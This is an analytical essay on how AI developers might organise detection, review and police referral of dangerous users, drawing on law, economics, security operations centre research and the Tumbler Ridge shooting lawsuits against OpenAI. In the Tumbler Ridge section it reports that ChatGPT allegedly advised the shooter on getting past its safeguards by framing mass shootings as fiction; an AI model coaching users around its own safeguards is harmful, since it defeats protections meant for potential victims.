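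In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), Klonick replied that hardly any scholar holds the simple view of moderation that Douek attacks. Douek had cited eight works as examples of this view, including one by Klonick. Klonick quotes several of them to show that they discuss automated removal, trade-offs and outside pressure at length. Klonick also thinks that any sensible system should include individual appeals, and that most of Douek's reforms are old. The new one is a government agency to oversee the quality of moderation, which Klonick considers dangerous to free speech.

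Klonick does not discuss the wall itself, and a company that builds one voluntarily avoids the danger of government control. But another of Klonick's objections does apply to AI developers, and it draws on Ethan Bernstein's finding that closer observation of factory workers could lead them to hide what they were doing. Enforcement staff who know that an auditor will read their notes might likewise write more convincing notes without making better decisions. Ari Waldman, who reviewed Douek's article for Jotwell, an online law journal, was more sympathetic but shared the worry about work done for show. Waldman supports separating moderation staff from departments with conflicting motives.

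Even strictly separated teams may use the same tools. *Separation of Functions for AI* (Elkin-Koren and Perel, 2020) points out that platforms use the same data, labels and algorithms to target advertising and to remove posts. It proposes independent tools that would run on a platform's data but serve public aims. AI developers face an equivalent risk, as with Clio, where the model that checked the classifiers might have shared their errors. Giving researchers their own manager and budget would not remove that risk.

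### What happens when a company rewards bans

Separation can help even when nobody is biased. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employee who divides effort between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured task makes the employee put more effort into it. If the tasks compete for the employee's time and energy, some of that effort comes out of the other task, and the employer has to set this loss against the gain. In a simple version of the model, the best bonus is proportional to

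B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of the same effort on the unmeasured one. The number k is the amount of effort that the unmeasured task loses for each unit that the measured task gains. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 3 and k is 0.4, the result is −0.2, so the employer does best to pay no bonus at all. When the result is positive, the best bonus is still smaller if the measure is unreliable and the employee dislikes risk.

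As a hypothetical example, an enforcement team has four days a week to divide between finding accounts to ban and rechecking last week's bans. The team takes the easiest cases first, so successive days of searching produce 100, 80, 60 and 40 correct bans. Successive days of rechecking uncover 40, 26, 10 and 5 wrongful bans, which the team reverses. The company values one reversal as much as three correct bans. It therefore wants the team to spend two days on each task, which is worth as much as 180 + (3 × 66) = 378 correct bans.

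The company can count bans, but it cannot tell how many wrongful ones the team has failed to reverse. If it rewards the team for bans, the team spends all four days searching. On a fixed salary, the team has no financial reason to prefer either task, so it follows the company's priorities, but it works less hard and does only three days' worth of work. The company could also create two teams with two days each. It would reward the searchers for bans and pay the checkers a fixed salary, and the checkers would do a day and a half of work.

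| Arrangement | Days' work searching | Days' work rechecking | Correct bans | Wrongful bans reversed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company wants | 2 | 2 | 180 | 66 | 378 |
| One team with a reward for bans | 4 | 0 | 280 | 0 | 280 |
| One team on a fixed salary | 2 | 1 | 180 | 40 | 300 |
| Two teams, with a reward for searchers only | 2 | 1.5 | 180 | 53 | 339 |

The single team with a reward produces the most bans and the least value. Two teams do better than one because the company can reward searching without drawing anyone away from rechecking. Holmström and Milgrom reach the same conclusion about job design in general, that an employer should put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another.

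The example depends on two generous assumptions. The first, also in the original model, is that people on a fixed salary will do a reasonable amount of work anyway. The second is that earning more for each ban does not make the searchers careless, though it may lead them to stop looking closely at doubtful cases. Thirteen extra wrongful bans a week, if nobody reversed them, would cancel the advantage of two teams over one team on a fixed salary.

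A promotion or a dashboard target could have the same effect as a financial reward, and an investigator may enjoy catching people more than rereading old cases. The problem would shrink if the company had a good estimate of how many bans were wrong, because it could then reward accuracy as well as volume. Enforcement researchers could supply that estimate, provided their rewards did not depend on the result.

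### One investigator or two advocates

In *Advocates*, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) ask whether an organisation should have one investigator look for evidence on both sides of a question or appoint an advocate for each side. In their basic model, the organisation cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it can base rewards only on the final decision.

Suppose the company restricts the novelist's account while it investigates the possible threat. It bans the account if it finds strong evidence of danger and restores it if it finds strong evidence of innocence. If nobody finds anything, or if strong evidence on both sides cancels out, the restriction stays. An investigator who worked hard and found evidence on both sides then looks the same as one who did nothing. The company cannot reward investigators for a continued restriction without rewarding idleness, so it rewards them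 only for bans and restorations.

Suppose each search takes one unit of effort and has a 30% chance of finding strong evidence. An investigator who searches on one side has a 30% chance of a reward. Searching on both sides raises the chance only to 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because the investigator gets nothing if both searches succeed. The second search adds 12 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the reward is at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3 units. At that reward, the company pays an average of 3.5 units for two units of effort.

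Two advocates would cost the company less than a lone investigator. Each is rewarded only when the decision favours their side, which happens 21% of the time if both search. A reward of 1/0.21, or about 4.8 units, is enough to make each search worthwhile, and the company pays two units in total on average. If each search had a 50% chance of success, a lone investigator would gain nothing from doing the second search, and no reward based on the decision could make that person do both.

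A company can usually observe more than it could in the model. Its records may show which messages an investigator opened, and a manager can ask for a written account of the innocent explanations the investigator considered. This information would make it easier to motivate a single investigator. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side, a problem Dewatripont and Tirole discuss.

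Two advocates would probably take longer than one investigator, so they suit a disputed ban better than an imminent threat of violence. The user could be one of the advocates in an appeal, but may not know what evidence the company has. The novelist sent the manuscript without explaining the real address, perhaps because nobody had said the address was the problem. A second employee with access to the case could have asked about it.

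### Teams under one chief executive

Madison's branches could resist one another because they had different sources of authority. Voters elect members of Congress, and federal judges can keep their posts for life. In a company, the chief executive can usually dismiss the head of any team, cut its budget or overrule its decisions. A head of enforcement research who embarrasses the company has no separate source of authority to rely on. If both teams want to please the same boss, their ambitions may not counteract each other.

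US agencies have recently become more like companies in this respect. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials must be removable to remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*).

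This is similar to TSPA's case for a centralised team, in which one person answers for everything. A chief executive could use the same argument against an audit team that nobody in the company could overrule. The argument is less convincing from a chief executive, because the users whose accounts the company closes have no vote on who holds that job.

The ruling did not abolish the separation of staff inside agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules like those in the Administrative Procedure Act, although the decision may affect the position of administrative law judges. ACUS found in 1986 that internal separation seemed, on the whole, to work satisfactorily even though the chains of command met at the top. So investigators and judges can report to the same agency head and still have some protection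 from each other.

But Congress wrote those restrictions and the courts enforce them, whereas a chief executive may be able to remove an inconvenient internal wall without telling anyone outside the company. Separation between teams is therefore poor protection against a chief executive who wants the wrong result. That protection has to come from outside the ordinary chain of command, for instance from internal audit.

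Separation can still reduce mistakes that the developer's leaders don't want. A reviewer who did not make the original decision has less reason to defend it, even if both people work for the same boss. Holmström and Milgrom's argument also works without independent branches, because it assumes a single employer who wants both tasks done well. If that employer cared only about the number of bans, the argument would give no reason to expect separation to protect users.

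The arguments for a separate review of bans do not easily justify separating detection from enforcement. The Supreme Court allowed the Wisconsin board to investigate and judge the same doctor, and neither economic model gives a reason to stop the person who finds an abusive account from closing it. The main worry is that a banned user, unlike the doctor, gets no hearing first. A developer could address much of that worry by offering a quick appeal to someone who had no part in the ban, while still letting the investigator act at once.

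## Detection as a separate job: evidence from security operations centres

The legal and economic arguments give little reason to separate detection from enforcement, but computer security teams have long divided up similar work. A security operations centre (SOC) monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. *Security Operations Center* (Vielberth, Böhm and colleagues, 2020) dates the first SOCs to about 2005, so these teams have had two decades to try different arrangements. Their problem is much like an AI developer's. Software raises more alerts than people can study closely, and nearly all are harmless, but any one might be a real attack.

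### From alert to response

*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical SOC as a series of tiers. Sensors on the network record activity, and detection rules turn some of it into alerts. A rule might raise an alert when one account logs in from two continents within an hour. A first-tier analyst reviews the alert and either closes or escalates it. A second-tier analyst then works out which systems the attack has reached, and can block the activity or deactivate an account. In large organisations, higher tiers hunt for attacks that no rule caught and test the defences by attacking them.

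Somebody also has to write the rules and tune them so that they raise fewer useless alerts. In some SOCs, specialist detection engineers do this, while in others the analysts do.

| Role in a SOC | Task | Counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and detection rules | Raise alerts | Classifiers, blocklists, hash-matching and user reports |
| First-tier analyst | Closes or escalates each alert | Reviewer working through a queue, sometimes supplied by an outside firm |
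| Second-tier analyst | Investigates escalated alerts | Investigator, for example in OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team |
| Responder | Stops the attack and coordinates with lawyers and other departments | Whoever can ban a user or refer a case to the police |
| Threat hunter | Looks for attacks that no rule caught | Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team |
| Detection engineer | Writes and tunes the rules | Engineer who builds classifiers and sets thresholds |

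The policy function has no obvious counterpart in a SOC, because the owner of a network decides what is allowed on it. A first-tier analyst who closes an alert is making what an AI developer would call an enforcement decision. So in a SOC, detection and enforcement are split mainly between the engineer who writes a rule and the analyst who reads the alerts it produces.

Good detection is of little use if the team that receives the alarm ignores it. In 2013 attackers stole credit card data from customers of Target, a US retailer. Target had recently installed a $1.6 million detection system, which flagged the attackers' software. The company's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons are unknown. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, suggest that the Minneapolis staff may not have trusted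 the new system. The staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malicious software automatically.

### 900 dangerous users among 100,900 flags

People stop trusting alarms when almost all of them are false, which can happen even if a detector rarely flags harmless accounts. Suppose an AI service has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to dangerous users. Its detector has 90% recall, so it flags 900 of the dangerous accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,000 harmless accounts, or about 100,000. Reviewers therefore receive about 100,900 accounts and have to open 112 on average to find one dangerous user.

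At five minutes an account, this takes about 8,400 hours. To finish within a month, the company needs 70 reviewers who each spend 120 hours reading.

Now suppose the detection team lowers the threshold. Recall rises to 95%, but the detector flags 0.3% of harmless accounts, so the reviewers receive about 300,900 accounts. The extra 200,000 accounts include only 50 more dangerous users. If the company hires no more reviewers, the time for each account falls from five minutes to about 100 seconds. Suppose reviewers wrongly dismiss 5% of the real cases when they have five minutes, and 20% when they have 100 seconds.

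| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged | 100,900 | 300,900 |
| Time for each account | 5 minutes | 100 seconds |
| Dangerous users the detector misses | 100 | 50 |
| Dangerous users the reviewers dismiss | 45 | 190 |
| Dangerous users found in the end | 855 | 760 |

The service now catches 95 fewer dangerous users, but the detection team can report that it has halved its misses. The reviewers seem four times worse at their job than before, although they did not choose the threshold. If one of the 190 dismissed users attacks somebody, an inquiry will find that the detector flagged the account and a reviewer dismissed the flag.

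Fear of blame can also make reviewers too cautious. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed staff at outsourced SOCs, which monitor other companies' networks for a fee. An engineer at one SOC said most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they reported a lot of them. Reviewers at an AI developer could similarly protect themselves by escalating every doubtful account, which would leave investigators with more cases than they could handle.

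Separate teams could avoid this if the company judged both by the last row of the table, or put them under one manager responsible for it. Anthropic's Safeguards department has such a manager, while OpenAI spreads the two jobs over several departments. But the last row, like recall, is hard to measure.

### False alarms and benign triggers

Real SOCs face similar numbers. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws on 115 million network alerts collected from one SOC over four years, about 79,000 a day. People who see so many harmless alerts can become tired and stop taking them seriously, which security researchers call alert fatigue.

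Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives. Interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant happened, from what one of them called benign triggers, where the rule correctly detected an activity that had an innocent explanation. The 99% in the paper's title is one interviewee's estimate, and most of the alarms behind it were probably benign triggers.

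One customer of an outsourced SOC apparently sold fold-down side tables called "drop tables". Attackers use the command "drop table" to delete part of a database, so every sale set off a false alarm. The SOC couldn't switch off the rule because a real attack would look the same.

Kokulu and colleagues seem to contradict this study. They interviewed eight analysts and ten managers, and 15 of the 18 did not think false positives were a major problem. Interviewees in the two studies may have meant different things by the term, since someone who regards benign triggers as a normal part of the job might not count them as false positives. Both samples are small, and the researchers recruited partly through people they already knew, so neither study is enough to establish how common the problem is.

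The flag on the novelist who asked a chatbot about the guards at a real building was a benign trigger. The classifier correctly identified the conversation as being about violence, and a classifier that recognised violence more accurately would flag it again. A system that took the previous three weeks of drafting into account would help, as would a clearer rule about real addresses in fiction. The engineers can't tell from a count of false positives which remedy they need, so they need the reviewers to explain why the flags were wrong.

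### When analysts cannot change the rules

Analysts trust alarms more when they have written the rules themselves. Several analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues thought that rules they had designed for a particular organisation worked well. They had much less respect for commercial tools that raised an alarm without giving the reason. Analysts then have to work out the reason from raw data, and sometimes they take no action because the evidence is too vague.

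An analyst who can't change a rule also has to deal with the same mistake repeatedly. Three of Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees said tuning was quicker and more accurate when their organisation had built its own tools, because its engineers could respond faster than an outside vendor. AI developers usually build their own classifiers, so they should have this advantage, but they could lose it if reviewers work for an outside firm and have no direct contact with the engineers.

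*A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* reports that knowledge of how a SOC operates is not written down explicitly and that staff pass it on to one another. If reviewers at AI developers are similar, their written feedback on why a flag was wrong may leave out the knowledge they used to decide the case. An engineer might learn more from spending a day in the review queue than from reading a hundred feedback forms.

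The division of labour also affects how long analysts stay interested in their work. *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (Sathya Chandran Sundaramurthy and colleagues, 2015) proposes an explanation of burnout, drawing on fieldwork in which students worked inside SOCs and reflected on what they saw. *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* describes the wider project, which covered two corporate SOCs and one at a university.

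Microsoft summarises the model as a cycle of skills, empowerment, creativity and growth. Analysts with more skills can have more freedom to act, which lets them find new ways to handle unfamiliar problems and learn more as they do. The cycle can also run in reverse. When the work never varies, analysts have few chances to be creative, so they stop learning, and managers have less reason to trust them with anything harder. A reviewer who only closes or escalates accounts is in this position. Helping to improve a classifier would give that reviewer more variety and some control over the queue. Sundaramurthy and colleagues based the model on close observation, but they did not test whether people who tune their own rules burn out less often.

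There is good reason to limit this freedom, though. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues, "I can eliminate 100% false positives", but only by missing some real attacks. An exhausted analyst has a motive to silence a noisy rule, especially if managers count how many alerts each analyst closes. The SOC might not discover the mistake until an attacker got through. Analysts can keep the job of tuning with much less of this risk if, for example, an engineer tests each proposed change on past attacks before it takes effect.

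### Why some SOCs merge the roles

Some SOCs have no tiers. An analyst at one of these told Kokulu and colleagues that when a tool failed, the group did the work by hand and trained anyone who did not know how. An analyst at another SOC wanted to abolish tiers because they limit what analysts at each level can see. These are only two opinions, and the study did not compare the results of SOCs with and without tiers.

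Small teams may not need written procedures. A security chief told Alahmadi and colleagues that the company's whole SOC fitted into part of one room, so an analyst who was unsure about an alarm could turn round and ask the manager. Outsourced SOCs with many customers relied more on written procedures. An AI developer with thousands of flags a day can't run its whole operation from one room, but a specialist team for a rare and serious harm might be small enough to work this way.

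Separation also makes performance harder to measure. One manager's SOC only detected incidents and passed them to other teams, and its figures for how quickly it dealt with incidents were inaccurate because they depended on when those teams finished. An AI developer that separates detection from enforcement would have the same difficulty. If a user remains active for three days after a flag, the delay might be in the detector's queue, the review or the decision to ban.

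Managers and analysts disagreed about metrics and automation. Half of the analysts whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed thought their SOC's metrics were poor, compared with one manager in ten. Some analysts suspected managers of using the figures to make the SOC look better. Managers were also more likely to think they had too little automation (78%, compared with a third of analysts). With so few interviewees, the exact percentages mean little. But the people who choose the targets and tools don't work through the queue themselves, and this gap can exist in a SOC with a single reporting line.

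### AI triage and the case for tiers

SOCs have tiers largely because expert time is scarce. Junior analysts check each alert quickly and pass only a few to specialists. If an AI system could investigate every alert thoroughly, the quick check would serve little purpose, and the SOC could remove one handoff.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested AI triage on 1,247 alerts from recorded network activity, 225 of which came from a simulated attack. The AI had to search the logs for evidence and then close or escalate each alert. All five standard ways of organising its work missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, often because the AI treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing was wrong. In two of the five, the AI reviewed its own conclusion, which introduced more errors than it corrected. One method corrected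 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that divides the job among three AI agents. An investigator gathers evidence and proposes a conclusion, a challenger criticises it without seeing the investigator's reasoning, and a judge decides. The system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, giving the final decision to the challenger increased false positives from one to nine, so the separate judge seems to have helped.

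Most of the improvement probably came from better investigation and not from dividing the roles, so this result does not prove that separate roles work. In the smaller test, a version in which the investigator worked alone scored 0.917 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The full system scored 0.952, and the difference could be due to chance. The best standard method scored 0.744, though on the full set of alerts.

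*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) also replaces a single model with several specialised agents. Four of the seven authors work for the company Fluency Security.

The high failure rates are already out of date. Tsegai and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), the newer GPT-5 recognised false alarms almost perfectly in two small sets of 100 and 35 alerts, and companies have released stronger models since. The paper also suggests that advanced models may need less elaborate support.

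Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. The divided system cost about 11 cents an alert, so it could examine all 100,900 flagged accounts in the invented service for about $11,000. If its error rates were also the same there, it would pass on about 2,000 accounts, some 870 of them dangerous. The 70 reviewers could then spend four hours on each account instead of five minutes. A company that could get these results would want 70 investigators and no first-tier reviewers, but nobody has shown that results from network logs apply to private conversations.

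The AI would then close nearly 99,000 accounts without anyone having read them, including about 28 that belonged to dangerous users. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) propose checking a sample of the alerts that the AI closes. Their system also automates the feedback from analysts to detection engineers by rewriting its own triage instructions to fit analysts' past decisions. They tried it on four kinds of alert from a large company's SOC. On later alerts, it caught every threat in three of the kinds and 81% in the fourth.

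But a "threat" in this experiment was any alert that an analyst had escalated. If analysts regularly dismissed a certain kind of attack, the system would learn to dismiss it too and still get a perfect score. So even with faster feedback, someone still needs to check the analysts' decisions independently.

Analysts can still resolve some alerts that an AI assistant cannot, because they know what is normal on their network. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university SOC and built an AI assistant that investigates alerts and drafts reports. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 cases. They kept at least some of its text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Of the 40 alerts that the assistant labelled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of these involved a type of connection that looks suspicious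 but is ordinary on a network full of students' own devices. The analysts knew this from experience, but none of the assistant's tools provided that information.

The analysts could also rewrite the assistant's instructions, and trust in it grew more among those who did so more often. This fits what Alahmadi and colleagues heard about rules that analysts write themselves. But analysts who already liked the assistant may have been more willing to spend time adapting it. They also chose which cases to give it, so the percentages do not show how it would perform on the whole queue.

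Many practitioners don't want AI to take over these decisions. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations. Most valued AI for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected it for detecting and analysing attacks. One manager complained that an AI kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. Interviewees had previously worried mainly about false alarms, but now also feared that analysts would rely too much on AI and miss real attacks. The interviews began in January 2025, so some complaints are about models that companies have since replaced. One interviewee, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated part of the company's triage.

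AI triage weakens the case for tiers that differ only in how long somebody looks at an alert. Companies may still want a second person or system to check a serious decision. The results on self-review offer some support for this, although newer models may be better at finding their own mistakes.

### Protecting an employer and judging a customer

A SOC defends its own employer or a paying client, while an AI developer judges its customers, so the developer's wrongful decisions are more serious. An analyst told Thurner and colleagues that accidentally locking an account is "not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day. A banned chatbot user has no administrator to call and may have to wait for an appeal. A mistaken referral could send the police to an innocent person's home.

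SOC staff can also check innocent explanations more easily. Analysts at one SOC saw a flood of strange traffic and closed the case when they eventually learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. A reviewer at an AI developer could ask the novelist whether the attack was fictional, but a dangerous user would also say yes.

An attack that a SOC misses harms the company that runs or hires the SOC, so that company has a strong interest in finding out what went wrong. But when an AI developer misses a dangerous user, the victims may be strangers, and the developer may never learn what happened.

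Outsourced SOCs resemble AI developers in having customers, but they rarely have to decide whether a customer is the attacker. They warn customers about attackers and often leave the customers to respond.

The experience of SOCs gives AI developers good reason to let reviewers influence the classifiers that fill their queues, because recurring harmless patterns waste time in much the same way in both settings. It is much less useful for deciding whether the person who finds a dangerous user should also be able to ban that user, since a SOC seldom has to be fair to the people it locks out.

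## Enforcement decisions and the people who make them

In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. It decided not to tell the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Survivors and victims' families are suing the company. A good deal has come out about who took part in the decision not to report the user, but who made it is still in dispute.

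### The ban and the second account

The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18 at the time of the attack on 10 February 2026. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that around two dozen people were injured.

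OpenAI admits that it banned the account without alerting the police, and that Van Rootselaar opened a second one and kept using ChatGPT. The company says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge to apologise for not telling the police about the first account.

When a company bans a user it considers too dangerous to keep as a customer but makes no referral, nobody outside learns of the danger, and the company can no longer watch the account that revealed it. If OpenAI had left the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account open and monitored it, investigators might have seen a plan develop, though ChatGPT would have gone on answering a possible killer. ChatGPT continued to answer her after the ban anyway, without anyone monitoring the conversations. Owen (2026), in *Here's what to know about revelations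 in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents*, reports that the court filings include advice ChatGPT gave her on the day of the attack.

The conversations may also have been hard to interpret. According to The Canadian Press, the magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If so, a reviewer can't treat a fictional frame as a sign of innocence. This would make it harder to clear the novelist in the invented case, whose best defence is the manuscript.

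### Three accounts of one decision

The Wall Street Journal first reported the internal argument, and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises its findings. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations. Some thought the messages might point to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the company decided against it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the user's activity had not met OpenAI's standard for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

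The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the user posed a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In complaints filed in September 2026, plaintiffs add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and political relationships, overruled the investigators. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads that team. One complaint, which Bond quotes, alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes it but has no first-hand knowledge of it.

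Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon also denied that political or public relations factors played any part. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him.

| | OpenAI | Wall Street Journal | Plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff recommended | Not covered in Kwon's quoted statements | Some of about a dozen employees urged a referral | The investigations team recommended a referral |
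| Who decided | Not Lehane | The company's management | Lehane or someone under Lehane, with Altman's approval |
| Why there was no referral | The activity did not meet the standard | Reports OpenAI's explanation | To protect the company's reputation |

The difference in the first row affects how to judge the executives' refusal. If an entire team of specialists recommended a referral, the executives rejected the best judgement available to them. If the specialists disagreed, somebody had to decide, and the executives might have sided with those who thought the evidence too weak. The Journal's version fits either case, because "some" employees could include all the investigators or only a few.

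Kwon is defending a company that is being sued, and the plaintiffs' lawyers also have a case to win. Kwon's denial still carries some weight because it is specific and documents could contradict it. However, in the remarks that Bond and Claims Journal quote, Kwon does not name the person who did decide. Kwon's statement about reporting lines is in the present tense and dates from September 2026, so it does not establish who managed the investigators in June 2025. Reporting lines are also an incomplete guide to influence, since a public relations team can advise against a referral without managing anyone involved.

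OpenAI's job advertisements don't identify the executive above the investigators, but Kwon's answer does. Because the investigators and the lawyers both report to Kwon, a dispute between them can end without reaching Altman. The lawyers are also not a managerially independent check on the investigators, because if Kwon wanted fewer referrals, or more, both teams would have the same reason to go along.

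### Where the lawsuits stand

Families of seven victims sued in April 2026, accusing OpenAI and Altman of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the attack. On 2 September, 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, also filed complaints in a federal court in San Francisco. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims in all. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI was to blame for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

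OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss, as Weichel (2026) reported on 18 September in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Its lawyers argue that any case belongs in British Columbia, according to Proctor (2026) in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The provincial government announced on 21 September that it had filed its own suit in California instead, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

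On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of that history released. OpenAI had wanted it sealed, citing the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law among its reasons. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. The documents became public on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives.

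Corley's order decides only what the public may read, not whether OpenAI was negligent. The chat logs can help a reader judge how dangerous the user looked in June 2025, but they record only the user's exchanges with ChatGPT, so they can't show who at OpenAI refused the referral. Internal emails or approval records could show that, if the cases get far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain them.

OpenAI is fighting a similar suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where employees had read the conversations and debated them, but the second might still succeed. Even a verdict against OpenAI might not help much in deciding how to organise these teams,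 since a court could find the company negligent whichever executive had made the decision.

### Would investigators have called the police?

According to the Journal, OpenAI employees who wanted a referral had to persuade senior managers, so they did not have the authority to decide, at least in practice. Giving them that authority would have changed the outcome only if the investigators agreed with one another or had a rule for settling disagreements.

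Disagreement seems to have been normal. Press reports describe a meeting in 2025 at which investigators, operations staff, product policy staff and lawyers argued over about 10 cases. These were a large part of the work, because OpenAI typically made 15 to 30 referrals a year at that time. If it had referred all 10, they would have made up a third to two-thirds of a normal year's total.

There are good reasons to involve all four groups. The investigator knows the account best, and operations staff know how many similar accounts they see in a week. Product policy staff can say whether the case meets the written standard, and lawyers can say whether the company may disclose what it knows. The risk is that every group can object but none is responsible for the result. If a case needs everyone's agreement, the most reluctant group in effect holds the decision right, even if it formally belongs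 to someone else.

A simple model shows how much depends on the rule for disagreements. Suppose 12 employees judge each serious case independently. Each has a 50% chance of recommending a referral if the user is dangerous and a 5% chance if the user is harmless.

| Recommendations needed for a referral | Dangerous users referred | Harmless users referred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | Almost 100% | 46% |
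| 3 of 12 | 98% | 2% |
| 7 of 12 | 39% | Almost none |

All three rules give the decision to the same 12 people, but a majority vote misses most of the dangerous users, while letting any one person make a referral reports nearly half of the harmless users to the police. The middle rule gets excellent results only because the model assumes that people make mistakes independently. Colleagues who read the same messages and discuss them will tend to make the same mistakes, so no real group would do this well.

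In the Tumbler Ridge case, some of about a dozen employees wanted to tell the police. A rule that let a few employees trigger a referral would probably have led to one, but a majority vote might have ended in the same refusal as the managers' decision. Although the employees had no right to decide, this explains the outcome only if they would have decided differently from the managers.

### Reputation and the decision to call the police

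The plaintiffs argue that the people who made the decision were thinking about something other than safety. Their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, says Lehane was concerned about the political and public relations consequences if the matter became public. There is no public evidence that Lehane took part apart from the complaints, and OpenAI denies it. The worry is still plausible enough to deserve attention, because another company has had a documented problem of this kind.

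Meta ran a programme called cross-check for politicians, celebrities, business partners and other selected users of Facebook and Instagram. When Meta's ordinary process found that one of their posts broke the rules, the company often left the post up until other staff reviewed it. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, concluded in a December 2022 opinion that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights, the purpose Meta had emphasised. The Board was also concerned about the influence of public policy staff, whose work includes relations with governments. It recommended that specialist teams, free from political and economic influence, decide which users get the extra review.

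A Meta employee who needs a minister's goodwill next month is badly placed to decide whether to remove the minister's post today. Meta's process gave such employees a part in choosing who got special treatment and in reviewing the posts, so nobody had to order a moderator to spare anyone. Douek's wall between enforcers and lobbyists would prevent this kind of interference.

Tumbler Ridge differs because Van Rootselaar was not powerful and OpenAI had nothing to gain from protecting her. Any concern about reputation would have been about OpenAI's own. In 2025, a referral could have led to news stories about a company that reads private conversations and reports its customers to the police. Since the shooting in February 2026, it has been more embarrassing for the company to have read such conversations and told nobody. An executive who cared only about publicity would have opposed doubtful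 referrals before the shooting and favoured them after it.

OpenAI's recent figures show that it has become far more willing to make referrals. Honest managers who had learned from a terrible mistake would also make more referrals, so the increase is consistent with both explanations. A better test would compare cases from before the shooting in which the evidence was equally strong but the risk of bad publicity differed. The plaintiffs' theory would look much stronger if OpenAI had referred an obscure user without hesitation but held back on a similar case likely to attract reporters.

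Removing public relations staff from the process would also solve only part of the problem. Kwon, as chief strategy officer, presumably has an interest in how the company fares, and so does Altman. Every senior executive has some stake in OpenAI's reputation, so the Board's remedy works best for routine decisions that never reach senior executives, and less well for rare, alarming cases, which are the most likely to reach them.

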